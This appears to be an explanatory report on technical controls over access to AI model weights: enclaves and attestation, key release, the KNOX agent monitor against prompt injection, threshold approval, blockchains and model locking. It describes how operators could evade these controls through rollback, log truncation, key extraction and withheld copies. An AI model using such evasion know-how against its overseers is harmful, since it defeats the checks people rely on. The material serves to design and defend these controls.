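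7. A requester's app checks the enclave's attestation in the same way, then encrypts the prompt and the requester's credentials so that only this enclave can read them.
8. The decision point checks the credentials and applies the rules, using the classifier's label for the answer. The enforcement point returns an encrypted answer or a refusal.

If the decision is "deny", the operator can't serve the request anyway, because it has no readable weights.

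Step 6 is necessary because the measured code doesn't identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loading program that works for many models and seldom needs changing, so without a check on the weights, an operator could load a cheaper model into a genuine enclave. The image must not contain secrets, because the operator can read it before it starts. The operator can also read the policy's rules this way, but can't change them without being detected.

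The operator still controls the network and can set the machine's clock. It could try to make an expired credential look current or supply an outdated list of revoked credentials. The enclave should therefore request a signed date and a current list from an outside service, include a fresh random number with each request, and refuse access if no valid reply arrives. The operator could still block these replies, but that would only deny people access.

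Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two designs by where prompts are decrypted. The simpler one protects the weights, but a service decrypts prompts before forwarding them to the enclave, so the service provider can read what users write. In the other, only the enclave can decrypt prompts.

### Who controls the release of the key

Whoever chooses which measurements the key server accepts also chooses the policy. They could approve a program that has no credential check, or one that writes the weights to disk. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) says that the decision about what to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver".

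The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is mainly about a developer that rents machines from a cloud company. It compares three places for the key server.

| Location of the key server | Who could misuse it to decrypt the weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service, in the developer's account | The cloud company, or an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account | One edit to the access settings is enough |
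| A machine the developer controls | The developer, or an intruder on that machine | The developer has to build a secure server that checks attestations correctly |
| Inside the enclave | Nobody directly, if the hardware and code are sound | Some enclaves can't store a key safely through a restart |

The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but it gives the untrusted party a way to get the key. For the two highest security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which cover models that would be dangerous if stolen, the key has to stay inside an enclave. Someone must still decide which later versions of the program may receive the key, so control over it passes to whoever sets that rule.

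Anthropic's prototype differs from the general design because not all AI chips fully support enclaves. The company was exploring a small loader in a separate virtual machine instead. Only the loader handles unencrypted weights, and it runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build server has signed. Anthropic relies on its cloud suppliers to secure the building and the hypervisor. A separate server decrypts each prompt and prepares it for the model, so the loader alone doesn't hide prompts from Anthropic.

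In this prototype, Anthropic approves the code and controls the key. This can protect Anthropic from a thief or a dishonest employee, but it doesn't bind Anthropic as a company. Anthropic was considering letting other parties check the code and run independent key servers. It described all this as early research and didn't promise a product.

NVIDIA's architecture runs the model on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Introduction* presents this as a way for frontier developers to sell models to companies that don't want their data to leave the building. The developer supplies the encrypted weights and the virtual-machine image. The customer runs the machines and decides what data goes in, where the answers go and what the logs may contain. In the version described in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the security company Fortanix supplies the software that checks attestations and releases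 keys.

The developer again holds the decisive power, because it sets the conditions for releasing the model key. The customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. But NVIDIA describes a key-release procedure in which the key server is on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against giving anyone but the model's owner control of that server if only software rules protect it, because whoever runs it could use it to decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers the architecture doesn't cover. A developer that distrusts its customer should therefore run the key server itself or have a third party run it.

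A malicious image from the developer could send the customer's data out of the building, which NVIDIA lists as another uncovered danger. The customer can limit the enclave's network connections and ask for an outside audit of the code.

Neither design gives a regulator any control. If a regulator requires a rule that bars certain customers, the developer can approve a new version without the rule, and the attestation will accurately identify the new version. To prevent this, the regulator would need to share control over the release of keys.

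### Approving updates and preventing rollback

Any change to the measured code produces a new measurement, which the key server rejects until someone adds it to the server's list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that every party with something at stake should be able to read the source code before that happens. The developer needs to know that the program won't leak the weights, and users need to know that it won't leak their prompts. By the same reasoning, a regulator should have to approve any change to its own rules or to the code that applies them.

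Whoever compiles the source into a working program can add something that isn't in the source, so reading the source isn't enough. In a reproducible build, the same source always produces an identical program. One party publishes the program, the others compile the source themselves, and all of them compare results. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still unusual and could be especially hard for large, closed-source AI software.

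A small loader needs fewer approvals, but it can also hide changes to the programs it runs. In Anthropic's prototype, those programs can change without altering the loader's measurement, as long as each has a valid signature. The holder of the signing key then approves those updates, regardless of what is on the key server's list.

Once a new version of the policy is in use, the key server must stop accepting the old one. Suppose version 1 lets a customer fine-tune M, and version 2 bars that customer. If the key server still accepts version 1, the operator can start it and keep serving the customer. The attestation will be genuine, since the enclave is running version 1.

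The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), an industry guide, recommends accepting both the old and new versions during an update and removing the old one once the new one has been shown to work. This avoids downtime when an operator updates many machines gradually. However, a dishonest operator can choose the older policy while both are valid, so the overlap should be short when an update tightens a rule. If the new version is faulty, the developer can issue a third version that combines the earlier code with the current rules.

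An old version can also have a security flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker could start a retired, vulnerable enclave, break into it and use its remaining access to decrypt the model. The software built into the chips, called firmware, carries the same risk. Google Cloud's *release notes* report vulnerabilities in Intel's enclave firmware in February 2026 and in AMD's enclave technology in April. After each fix, the verifier has to refuse machines that still run the flawed version. Manufacturers can help by blocking downgrades to older firmware. For example, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that one line of its GPU systems doesn't support downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

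Even a strict key server can't recall a key it has already released. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so an operator could keep an old version of the program running for months. The developer can prevent this by making the program stop unless it receives a new signed permission every day. That check has to be in the first version, because an operator that prefers the old rules won't install it later.

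### KNOX

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built and tested *KNOX*, a system that makes rule-checking part of what the hardware attests. It is meant for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments where companies test AI systems before release. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up these sandboxes. KNOX checks AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser.

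One model, the planner, reads the user's request before the agent sees any outside material. It writes a manifest that lists the expected tool calls in order, the operating-system functions each tool needs, the laws that apply, and the conditions for stopping. A second model, the executor, then carries out the task. A monitor in the same enclave checks each tool call the executor proposes and blocks any that differ from the manifest. This guards against prompt injection, in which a web page or an email contains instructions meant to hijack the agent.

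Compliance with data-protection law can't be checked by exact comparison, so the monitor describes each disclosure by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and grounds for sending it. Another model judges whether the EU's data-protection regulation (GDPR) or the US health-privacy law (HIPAA) allows it. These five facts work like the attributes in an access policy. For example, it may be lawful to send a patient's test results to an insurer for payment but unlawful to send them to a marketing company.

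KNOX records every action and verdict in a chain of hashes:

*c<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*c*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∥ *seq<sub>i</sub>* ∥ *m<sub>i</sub>*)

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the hash of the *i*-th record and *seq<sub>i</sub>* is its number in the sequence. Altering, removing or reordering a record changes the last value in the chain. The hardware signs that value, so several regulators can check the same record without trusting each other or the company.

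In tests, KNOX ran on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, with a pool of 400 cases across 40 simulated services, such as Gmail and Slack. The monitor made no errors on unexpected tool calls or stop conditions. It couldn't detect system functions called from inside a tool, so on its own it prevented only 74% of the violations in a 100-case test. Adding restrictions in the operating system raised this to 100%.

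The legal judgements were less reliable. The test used 150 cases, half of them violations, and counted only those in which the executor sent protected data.

| Executor model | Violations blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

Attestation shows which judge model made a decision, but not whether the decision was right. The same limit applies to the classifier in the worked policy.

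KNOX added less than 1% to the running time. A hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds, while the tasks took from a few seconds to several minutes. These figures exclude the overhead of running the models in an enclave.

The tests used models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and tools that returned placeholder answers. The hardware report also doesn't directly confirm that the operating-system restrictions for each request were in place, so Duddu and colleagues propose adding them to the measurement. In ordinary use, the exact comparison would also block an agent that found a harmless alternative to the planned steps. The researchers accept this in a sandbox, where the share of blocked actions is useful evidence for a regulator.

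### Speed and scale

Published measurements of enclave overhead vary widely. NVIDIA tested the model Qwen3.5-397B on a server with its B300 GPUs. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested several models on B300 and older H200 servers. They work at Tinfoil, which runs models in enclaves, so both companies have a commercial interest in the technology. The table shows the B300 results.

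| Task | Effect of turning on protection |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once, adapted software | 1.0% to 7.5% less output |
| Gemma 4 31B on one GPU, 8 requests at once, short prompts, standard software | 22% less output |
| Gemma 4 31B on one GPU, 8 requests at once, long prompts, standard software | 11% less output |
| Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs, one request, standard software | 118% longer wait between tokens |
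| Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs, 32 requests at once, standard software | 49% longer wait between tokens |
| Llama 3.3 70B, updating all weights in fine-tuning | 21% slower |
| Llama 3.3 70B, training a small set of added weights | 30% slower |

With protection on, the GPU still does arithmetic at nearly full speed, and most of the added delay comes from communication. Every command and piece of data that passes between the processor and the GPU goes through an encrypted staging area. Starting one piece of work on the GPU took 26 microseconds with protection on and 7.4 without it, and a model may need hundreds or thousands of these starts for each token (a word or part of a word). When the model serves many people at once, it does more work per command, so the relative slowdown is smaller.

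Software designed for enclaves avoids much of the delay by grouping commands and letting the main program run without waiting for each token to come back. Verma and Drean measured an overhead of about 1% with one such program. A developer should therefore be able to keep the overhead low for a busy service, but only by adapting its software.

Splitting a model across more GPUs adds communication between them. With one request, Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its normal speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight. Frontier models may need more GPUs than one server holds. NVIDIA supports protected connections among up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers. Its *Sizing and Performance* excludes running a model across several servers on platforms that don't support confidential computing between servers.

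These tests show that large open-weight models can run in enclaves on a single server at an acceptable speed, but they don't cover a closed frontier model spread over several servers. One of the systems NVIDIA used to validate its architecture for proprietary models has eight smaller GPUs with about 760 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports that SpaceXAI and Dell use the technology commercially to protect model weights on customers' premises.

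### What must still be trusted

An enclave shifts some of the trust placed in the operator to others, starting with the chip makers. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA keep much of their designs secret, so outsiders can't fully check that the isolation works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, found that it protects bulk data but not always the information around that data, and that proprietary components make analysis difficult. Somebody could also tamper with a chip or its firmware before delivery.

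The manufacturers' signing keys are just as important, because anyone who obtained one, or could certify a new one, could sign a false report for any code without owning a real chip. A government could pressure a manufacturer in its territory to sign false reports. Gloria Z doubts that countries would accept an arrangement that relied on chip makers from only one of them.

The verifier must compare reports with the right values. NVIDIA offers its own verification service, so a developer that uses it depends on one company both to make the GPU and to check its reports. The values must also cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. Otherwise, an operator might, for example, use a setting outside the measured image to switch off the credential check without changing the measurement. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits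 repeatedly found weaknesses in what the measurements left out.

An attestation shows which program is running, but even reviewed code can contain mistakes. A bug in how the program reads prompts could let an attacker take control of the enclave from inside. Information can also leak through side channels, such as the timing of operations, without anyone breaking the encryption.

Finally, the hardware has to be in a secure building, because researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some of the guarantees that enclaves offer. NVIDIA says its architecture doesn't protect against physical attacks, but for the most dangerous models, RAND recommends enclaves that do.

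In a cloud data centre, guards, cameras and locked cages make it harder for one dishonest employee to tamper with a machine. These measures offer little protection if the company itself is dishonest, because it employs the guards and controls the cameras. It can also work on a machine for months without anyone interrupting. Under NVIDIA's architecture, the developer faces this risk with every customer that keeps the model on its own premises.

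If an operator physically extracted one machine's signing key, it could sign false reports, obtain *K*, and decrypt its stored copy of the weights. The manufacturer could then revoke that machine's certificate, but the operator would still have the weights. A developer can lower this risk by releasing *K* only to registered machines in buildings that an independent party guards and inspects. It would be safer to keep the most dangerous models out of buildings that the untrusted operator controls.

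### Which of the six abuses an enclave stops

The table assumes that the hardware is sound and that the operator has never had a readable copy of the weights.

| Operator abuse | Does an enclave stop it? | Conditions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse a permitted request | No | The operator can switch off the machine or block the network |
| 2. Allow a forbidden request | Yes | The approved code must contain the whole policy and get current dates and revocation lists |
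| 3. Run a different model | Yes | The requester must check an attestation that covers the weights as well as the code |
| 4. Read prompts or test data | Mostly | Only the enclave may decrypt them, and timing and message lengths can still reveal something |
| 5. Copy the weights | Yes | Physical attacks remain the main danger |
| 6. Falsify the logs | Partly | The operator can't alter signed entries unnoticed but can withhold them |

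If the operator is also the developer, it normally has a readable copy of the weights left over from training. It can run that copy on another machine without any policy, so the enclave no longer prevents abuses 2 and 5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two remedies, which are to train the model inside an enclave or to destroy the readable copy after encrypting the weights. Outsiders would find it very hard to confirm that no readable copy had survived.

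An attestation also describes only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the same computer could run a second one, with another model and no monitoring. The operator couldn't load M there, because the key server would refuse to release *K*. But a regulator that wants to know everything a data centre runs needs other evidence. Gloria Z estimates that diverting 1% of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would provide 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 100 days, enough to reach a training limit in one proposed treaty.

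The operator's best way to tamper with the log is to delete the most recent entries. Each signed record confirms only the ones before it, so the shortened log still looks consistent. The enclave can guard against this by sending every entry to an outside party and waiting for a receipt before it releases an answer. The operator could block the receipt, but then the requester would get no answer.

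No enclave can force the operator to keep a machine running, and NVIDIA's architecture explicitly relies on the operator for availability. But the enclave can sign its refusals, so that an auditor can tell whether the policy denied them access. If the auditor gets no reply, they can't tell a deliberate refusal from a network failure.

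## Requiring several parties to approve

In the enclave designs described so far, one company, usually the developer, decides which versions of the policy can receive the decryption key. A threshold arrangement takes this power away from any single party by requiring at least *t* of *n* parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key or change a rule. The operator can be one of the *n* parties, but it cannot do either alone.

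### Signing and decrypting with a divided key

Shamir's secret sharing can divide a key among five parties so that any three can rebuild it. But whoever combines the shares then has the whole key and can keep a copy. Threshold cryptography avoids this by having the parties sign or decrypt with their separate shares, without ever reconstructing the key (ICMC, *Threshold Cryptography*, 2026).

In a threshold signature, each of *t* parties produces a partial signature, and anyone can combine these into one ordinary signature. This suits policy changes because a key server could refuse any new version of the policy that lacks the group's signature. The server could instead count separate signatures, which also shows who approved.

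An operator who can read the weights can run them on a machine that doesn't check signatures, so requiring several parties to sign won't stop that operator. Threshold decryption is stronger because the operator can't decrypt what it needs until enough parties cooperate. Any *t* of *k* parties can decrypt a message together, but a group of *t* − 1 learns nothing about it (Brzuska, Klooß and Woo, 2025).

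One common method hides numbers in exponents, as attribute-based encryption does. The parties jointly create a public key *h* = *g<sup>x</sup>*. Nobody knows *x*, but party *i* holds a Shamir share *f*(*i*) of it. To encrypt the key *K* that protects a model's weights, the developer picks a random number *r* and publishes

*A* = *g<sup>r</sup>* and *B* = *K* · *h<sup>r</sup>*.

Each party that approves the release computes a partial decryption, *D<sub>i</sub>* = *A*<sup>*f*(*i*)</sup>. If the threshold is three and parties 1, 2 and 3 approve, Lagrange's formula gives the multipliers 3, −3 and 1, so

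*D*<sub>1</sub><sup>3</sup> · *D*<sub>2</sub><sup>−3</sup> · *D*<sub>3</sub> = *g<sup>rx</sup>* = *h<sup>r</sup>*.

Dividing *B* by *h<sup>r</sup>* leaves *K*. The three parties have not revealed their shares, and their partial decryptions are useless for any other model, because each model has a different *A*.

Working software can already require several parties to approve a decryption. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites fitted a statistical model to encrypted lymphoma data, and every site had to contribute a partial decryption before anyone could read the results. The coefficients matched those of an unencrypted calculation to within 1.73 × 10<sup>−12</sup>.

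Standards are at an earlier stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit designs, and in October NIST was still holding preview talks ahead of full submissions. According to PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*, the designs previewed in January included a threshold version of the signature standard ML-DSA.

### Releasing weights with three of five approvals

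Suppose the five approvers for model M are its developer, the cloud company that will run it, a US government institute, a British one and an independent evaluator in a third country. A release could then work as follows.

1. The five generate the joint key together. The developer encrypts M's weights with *K*, encrypts *K* with the joint public key, and deletes *K*.
2. The cloud company asks for a release. Its request names the encrypted weights, the code that will run them and the machine.
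3. Each approver checks the request against the policy, and checks the enclave's attestation for itself.
4. Each one that agrees computes its partial decryption and encrypts the result with the enclave's public key.
5. Once the enclave has three partial decryptions, it combines them, recovers *K* and decrypts the weights.

The cloud company carries all these messages but can't read the partial decryptions. If it could, it could combine them and recover *K* on an ordinary machine. The approvers also have to check the enclave independently, because if four of them simply trust the developer's report, the five approvals provide no more assurance than the developer's alone.

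As with a single key server, the approved code should stop unless it regularly receives a new permission, which here requires approval from three of the five parties.

### How many approvals to require

A low threshold makes it easier for corrupt parties to take control, and a high one makes it easier for absent parties to block everything. Suppose each of the five is corrupt with probability 10% and, separately, unavailable with probability 10%, and that they are all independent. The chance that at least *m* of them are corrupt is

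Σ<sub>*k*=*m*</sub><sup>5</sup> C(5, *k*) · 0.1<sup>*k*</sup> · 0.9<sup>5−*k*</sup>

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* parties from five. For three or more, this is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00856, or 0.86%. The same formula gives the chance that too many parties are unavailable.

| Approvals required | Corrupt parties can release the key | Absences block a release |
|---|---|---|
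| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single key holder would allow an improper release 10% of the time and block a proper one 10% of the time. Requiring three of five key holders to approve reduces both risks to about a twelfth of that. Requiring all five almost rules out an improper release but blocks a proper one about 41% of the time.

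These figures assume that corrupt parties never refuse proper requests. If they do, each party has a 19% chance of failing to approve one. A three-of-five rule then blocks a proper release 5.1% of the time, and a five-of-five rule does so 65% of the time.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research ran into this problem in November 2025, when it had to void its own election. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* explains that three trustees held shares of the key to the results, all three had to take part, and one had lost their share. heise online's *WTF* observes that the association had evidently worried more about collusion than about locking itself out. The rerun required only two of the three trustees. With the 10% figures used above, absences would block a count 27% of the time when all three have to take part and 2.8% of the time when two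 are enough.

### Approvers that fail together

The arithmetic depends heavily on the parties being compromised independently, which is doubtful for those likely to approve access to a frontier model. Anthropic and its investors Amazon and Google, for example, would share commercial interests if they served on a panel together. Approvers may also buy their key-storage devices from the same manufacturer, so one flaw could expose all their shares. If an attack that captured one party always captured all five, a three-of-five requirement would fail 10% of the time, the same as a single party.

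Approvers can also fail together because they are subject to the same government. An order like the one the US gave Anthropic in June 2026 could reach every American approver on the same day. In the panel for model M, the developer, the cloud company and one institute are American. If there is a 5% chance that the US government orders all three to approve a release, on top of the independent risks, the chance of an improper release rises from 0.86% to 5.8%.

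The panel can reduce this risk by requiring at least one of the three approvals to come from a foreign approver. An improper release then happens 1.7% of the time. But the chance that absences block a proper release rises from 0.86% to 1.6%, because both foreign approvers may be unavailable.

Splitting one government's vote among several officials would not help much. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that states would have an incentive to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

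### A blockchain as a public decision point

The approvers need a record of the rules, the requests and their votes, and the operator could falsify a record it kept itself. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together. Allen and colleagues, in their survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, compare it to a public bulletin board where people can post messages but not remove them. A smart contract is a program that these computers all run on the contents of the record. It can act as a decision point by storing the policy, counting the approvals and publishing the result.

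Nobody can change a rule in such a contract except by the procedure written into it, and everyone can see each change and who voted for it. If an auditor's request is on the public record, an operator can't claim that it never arrived.

In *Dstack*, Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) describe a system of this kind that their company, Phala Network, built for programs in enclaves. To update a program, its developers publish the new version and submit its hash to a contract. Designated key holders, such as the developers, security auditors and community representatives, then sign. Once enough of them have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list of approved versions, and a separate key service starts giving the program's secrets to enclaves that run the new version. An administrator who installs an unapproved version gets no secrets and can't decrypt the program's data.

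The key service in *Dstack* comes in two forms. In the simpler one, every server holds the whole master key, so the service survives as long as one server does, but a break-in at any server exposes the key. In the other, each server holds a Shamir share of the key. The servers can replace all the shares from time to time without changing the key, so a thief has to steal enough shares to reconstruct it between two replacements.

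By default, anyone can read the requests on a blockchain, which could reveal which institute is testing which unreleased model. Every computer on the network also repeats every calculation, so running a large model on the chain would be far too expensive.

It also cannot control machines outside the chain. Allen and colleagues explain that a vote can directly change the code that runs on the chain. But an AI model runs elsewhere, so an operator who can read its weights can ignore a contract's "deny". In *Dstack*, the contract's decisions take effect only because the key service and the enclaves follow them, and Zhou and colleagues exclude attacks on the enclave hardware from their analysis.

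To give the group some leverage, a developer might deposit funds in a contract and lose them if it fails to prove that it trained a model according to the group's decisions. Allen and colleagues discuss this idea but find that methods for proving this fall far short of what state-of-the-art models would require.

Organisations that govern themselves through smart contracts usually weight votes by how many digital tokens each member owns. This favours the wealthy. Allen and colleagues add that members can sell their votes and that low turnout lets a minority decide. An access policy can avoid these problems by counting the signatures of named approvers instead of tokens.

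The survey finds that decentralised governance has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI. Bittensor, a network for training models across many participants, uses token votes, but for running parts of the network and distributing rewards. The survey concludes that established developers have little commercial reason to give up control unless regulators or competitors push them.

### The second copy

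These arrangements protect only the encrypted copy of the weights. As with an enclave, a developer that trained M on ordinary machines can keep an unencrypted copy and run, alter or sell it without anyone's approval. Raising the threshold or making the contract stricter does not prevent this.

The developer's management may not know about every copy of the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that training a large model takes many teams, so many people have access to the weights.

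Threshold approval can restrain an outside operator, such as a cloud company or a customer, that first receives the model in encrypted form, provided the developer doesn't secretly give it readable weights. To restrain the developer itself, the protection must begin before a readable copy exists.

### Locking the model during training

Model locking is the main proposal for doing this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips that encrypt the weights during training. A secure processor controls what enters and leaves each chip, and any piece of the model that leaves is encrypted by default. The developer can train and test the model on these chips, but using it anywhere else requires a key from an outside body, or from several parties that must decrypt jointly. The three-of-five panel would then control every copy outside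 the chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes suitable hardware, with each chip and its secure processor sealed in an enclosure that erases their secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The owner could send an encrypted model only to specified devices of the same kind, and those devices could be set to run it only with particular safeguards. Anyone could inspect the designs, and the enclosure would have to withstand attacks by a determined government.

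Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that locking doesn't stop the original developer from misusing the model on the locked chips. Preventing that requires further rules inside the hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that certain computations could require a licence signed by all, or a majority, of a group of governments.

A developer could also avoid the lock by training on ordinary chips, so governments would have to require locked chips for large training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate of one to five years of research before model locking is ready. Even then, ordinary chips would remain in use for years, and locking would not affect models whose developers already have readable weights.

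"Locking" has another meaning in computer engineering. *LLA* (2025) alters a finished model so that it works badly on any chip without the right secret key. This could hinder a thief who steals the altered model, but the process starts from readable weights, so the developer may still have the original.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, take a different approach, in which many participants train and run a model together and none of them ever holds all of it. Each participant has a few consecutive layers. An attacker might leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every layer, so neighbouring participants regularly scramble their weights in matching ways. If *V* is the last matrix of one part and *U* the first matrix of the next, they pick a random invertible matrix *T* and make the replacements

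*V* → *VT* and *U* → *T*<sup>−1</sup>*U*.

The two changes cancel out, since *VT* · *T*<sup>−1</sup>*U* = *VU*, so the model behaves as before. But parts collected at different times no longer combine into a working model.

In tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 rounds of scrambling left performance practically unchanged. Scrambling every 30 seconds slowed the running model by 3%. An attacker who tried to repair a mismatched set of parts by further training needed at least 60% of the data required to train the model from scratch. The protection assumes that most participants are honest and that any attacker has only a small share of the computing power. A frontier developer that owns all the machines could collect every part at once.

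### Approval before a training run

Several proposals would involve outside parties even earlier, by using chips that won't start a large training run until all the required parties have signed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Ansari reported that no prototype existed and rated the idea "speculative", the lowest of four grades of readiness. Open questions include how to manage the keys, what happens when one party doesn't respond, and how much delay the approvals would add.

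No prototype appears to have been published since. Long and colleagues showed in May that a group can train a small model without any member holding all of it, but their method has no step at which outsiders approve the run.

Ansari cites an estimate that full controls on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to get into wide enough use. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify agreements with each other on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

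### Deadlock and emergencies

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* examines deadlock in a scheme where states approve the rules that AI chips enforce. In the scheme's basic design, every approver must sign a change, so each has a veto. Each version of the rules expires after, say, three months, which forces chip owners to install the next one. If the approvers can't agree on the next version, every chip locks down.

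A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and so disable everyone else's. The design therefore lets a majority of approvers extend the current rules. If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could agree to stricter ones in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If there are only three approvers and an extension takes two, any two can make demands of the third. Alternatively, chips could fall back on a restrictive set of basic rules instead of shutting down, though this would be technically difficult in early versions.

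Letting a chip's licence expire is also the only dependable way to stop a model. Petrie and colleagues point out that the chip's owner controls what reaches it and can block a "stop" message. If renewal requires four of the five approvers for model M, any two can stop the model by refusing to sign, but absences alone would also stop it at 8.1% of renewals. Starting each renewal weeks before the deadline would lower that figure, because an approver who is away one day can sign on another.

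Sometimes the approvers must act quickly, for instance if attackers are exploiting a flaw in the enclave's code. If the panel let any two members approve an urgent repair, an attacker who controlled two members could approve malicious code disguised as a repair, so the chance of capture would rise from 0.86% to 8.1%. It would be safer to limit the emergency power to actions that can't expose the weights, such as pausing new releases or extending an existing permission by a few days.

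Many blockchain organisations have a comparable arrangement. Allen and colleagues describe "security councils", small groups of key holders who can overturn a vote if they suspect fraud or a takeover. An attacker who captures the council can also overturn votes.

### Choosing the approvers

Whoever appoints the approvers can control the outcome without breaking any cryptography. A developer that picks all five can choose its own suppliers and friendly consultants. Even a balanced panel may not stay balanced. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that an update can change how the system accepts later updates. Three of the five could vote to replace the other two and then lower the threshold to one. Changing the members should therefore require more approvals than an ordinary release, perhaps four of five, although two corrupt members could then block their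 own removal.

A larger panel is harder to corrupt but slower to act. If every member has to agree to a new restriction, the member most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be, and a larger panel will probably include someone who accepts even more risk. Smaller states may refuse to join a scheme run by a few powerful ones, so *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests giving the smaller states a joint seat.

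Ansari considers the power to disable chips remotely more a political problem than a technical one, because many states won't accept a system that gives someone else that leverage over them. Some proposals would share the power among several independent countries, but Ansari found none that had been worked out in detail.

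## Proving compliance and computing on encrypted models

Enclaves and key-release panels depend on trustworthy chips in secure buildings. Cryptography can remove some of that dependence. Zero-knowledge proofs let outsiders check what an operator computed without seeing the weights. Homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation each let an operator run a model without being able to read it. All three methods take far more computing than an enclave, but zero-knowledge proofs became much faster in 2026.

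### Committing to a model and a policy

A commitment is a short public value that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The operator hashes the weights together with a long random number and publishes the result, *C<sub>W</sub>*. The operator can't later claim that *C<sub>W</sub>* stood for other weights, and the random number keeps outsiders from testing guesses about the weights.

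The operator usually builds the commitment as a hash tree. It cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. To show that one block belongs to the file, it reveals that block and one neighbouring hash per level of the tree. The tree for a file of a billion blocks has 30 levels, so the operator reveals 30 hashes, or about a kilobyte, along with the block.

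An auditor who has tested a model can record its commitment, and a customer can later check that an answer came from a model with the same commitment. The operator can also commit to the access policy, including its list of accepted issuers. Deleting a rule would change this commitment, *C<sub>P</sub>*, just as it would change an enclave's measurement.

### What one proof would establish

To show that it followed the policy, the operator would prove that it knows weights *W*, a policy *P* and a requester's attributes *s*, backed by valid credentials, for which all of the following hold:

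- *W* matches *C<sub>W</sub>*, and *P* matches *C<sub>P</sub>*.
- *f<sub>P</sub>*(*s*, *o*, *a*, *e*) = permit.
- *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*) = *y*.

Here *f<sub>P</sub>* is the decision function of the committed policy, and *F* runs the model on prompt *x* with random seed *r* to produce answer *y*. The verifier sees the two commitments, the prompt, the answer, the seed, the date and a hash of the current revocation list. The weights and credentials stay hidden, and so does the policy if the operator wants it confidential. A regulator who shouldn't read customers' conversations could receive commitments to the prompt and answer instead of their text.

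Most work so far covers only the last condition. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove the model's computation but leave out the rest of the provider's pipeline. Adding the policy decision to the proof should take little extra computing, since it consists of a few signature checks and comparisons. However, rules 1 and 2 of the worked policy also depend on a classifier's label for the answer, so the operator would have to commit to the classifier and prove its computation too. That could add a noticeable amount of computing.

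The proof assumes that the date and the revocation list are correct. As with an enclave, an outside service has to sign both, and nothing guarantees that the classifier labelled the answer correctly.

### Why checking takes less work than computing

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and a method from the 1970s can check a matrix product faster than recomputing it. Suppose an operator claims that *Y* = *XW*, where all three are *n* × *n* matrices. The checker picks a random vector *v* and compares *Yv* with *X*(*Wv*). This takes about 3*n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications instead of *n*<sup>3</sup>. For *n* = 10,000, that is 300 million instead of a trillion. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, a wrong *Y* passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

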